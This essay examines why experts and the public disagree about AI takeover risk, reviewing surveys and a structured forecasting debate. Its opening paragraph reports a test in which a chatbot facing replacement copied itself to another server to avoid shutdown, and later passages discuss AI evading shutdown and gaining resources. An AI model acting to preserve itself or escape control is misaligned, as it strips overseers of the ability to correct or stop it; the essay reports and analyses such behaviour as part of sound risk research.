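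Nautilus found a similar problem in a 2025 lecture by Hinton, who said a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server because it really didn't want to be shut down. Transcripts of a test of this kind by Apollo Research show that people told the chatbot to pursue its goal "at all cost" and gave it an email explaining how it might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic system card. He defended his conclusion with the argument from instrumental convergence.

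The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that a person sent to fetch coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources first. She thinks chatbots seem to want to survive because they use language so well, and points out that nobody suspects a video generator of wanting to survive. Her warning about language is sensible, but the comparison is not quite fair, because a video generator makes a clip and stops, while an agent can meet obstacles, including a shutdown, before it finishes its task.

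### People who have less to gain

People with nothing to sell have shared the fear, which counts against the claim that it is only marketing. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Turing and Wiener had raised the possibility of losing control decades earlier. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, according to a September 2026 report by NDTV.

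A small calculation shows why such people deserve more attention than a company's publicity. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous, and its maker then says that it is. If danger is good publicity, the maker might say so 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false. The reader should then raise the estimate only to about 11%. Now suppose the warning comes from an employee who loses money by giving it, and who would do so 50% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false. The estimate should rise to about 36%. (All these numbers are invented.)

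Sincere people can still be wrong, and their agreement is weaker evidence if they did not reach their views independently. Many of those who warn about AI have read the same books, know one another and share sources of money. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought a survey of 2,778 of their colleagues leaned towards alarm. It also notes that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, had funding from groups that promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI.

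Marketing is also a poor explanation for some of the events of 2026. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, was the first to disclose it, and OpenAI later abandoned a launch because of its own model's behaviour. Companies can profit from reassurance too, since customers and regulators are easier to deal with when they feel safe. Attributing every warning and every reassurance to the same commercial motive therefore explains little about either.

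### What AI experts know and what they fear

Perhaps doubters have not heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in AI, 63% of whom had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew less about safety researchers' ideas tended to worry less. For example, 15% of those who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

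The table shows how the whole group and its subgroups responded to four statements. The last three columns give average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Agree, all experts | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
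| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to look them up.

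Their jobs could also produce the correlation. In a hypothetical group of 100 ordinary researchers, 20% know a certain term and 40% are worried, with no connection between the two. Ten safety researchers then join the group, all of whom know the term and are worried. Now 60% of those who know the term are worried, compared with 40% of those who don't, even though learning the term changed nobody's mind. Field's sample did include a small group of safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

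The most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a doubter could also use Field's reasoning to argue that their fear might come from unfamiliarity with engineering.

Field's survey included an experiment, which can separate cause from correlation. Each participant read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 per passage. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been the most likely to respond.

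### One argument, 500 people

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried something similar with the American public, in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024). They asked people how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, showed them one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. If the people who changed their answers had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in fifteen.

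One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates, but they rated it the third most compelling. People who chose their answers from buttons also gave much lower estimates than those who typed a number or moved a slider. In an earlier round of 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them.

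The argument from expert opinion did worst. The argument was that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. One reader of the results pointed out that 5% was lower than many participants' own estimates. The median starting estimate was 11%, so participants may have been sensible to lower theirs. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says that nobody checked it carefully for errors. It measured the immediate effect of one short argument, which may be a poor guide to what people would think after a month of reading.

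### Two months of argument

Longer discussion did not bring much agreement either. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute describe an eight-week exchange between 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the worried participants were specialists. Both groups read background material, debated online and in video calls, and summarised one another's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

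| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

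"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Estimates of its likelihood changed only slightly, and little of that change came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out.

The two groups understood each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The last row of the table covers the change closest to a takeover, though some participants might have welcomed it. The typical sceptic also expected this change, but four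 centuries later than the typical worried participant.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. But they calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the views of a typical pair of opponents.

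Much of the disagreement seemed to come from broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. In both groups, one of the best predictors of whether people would change their minds was whether their peers would. That may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind can be a sign of new evidence, but it could also keep a whole group wrong.

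Twenty-two people can't represent everyone who doubts or fears a takeover. The organisers chose them because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the worried participants. Most evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about the next two years, not the next eighty. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory would. They made their forecasts three years before the Hugging Face break-in, so they might answer differently now.
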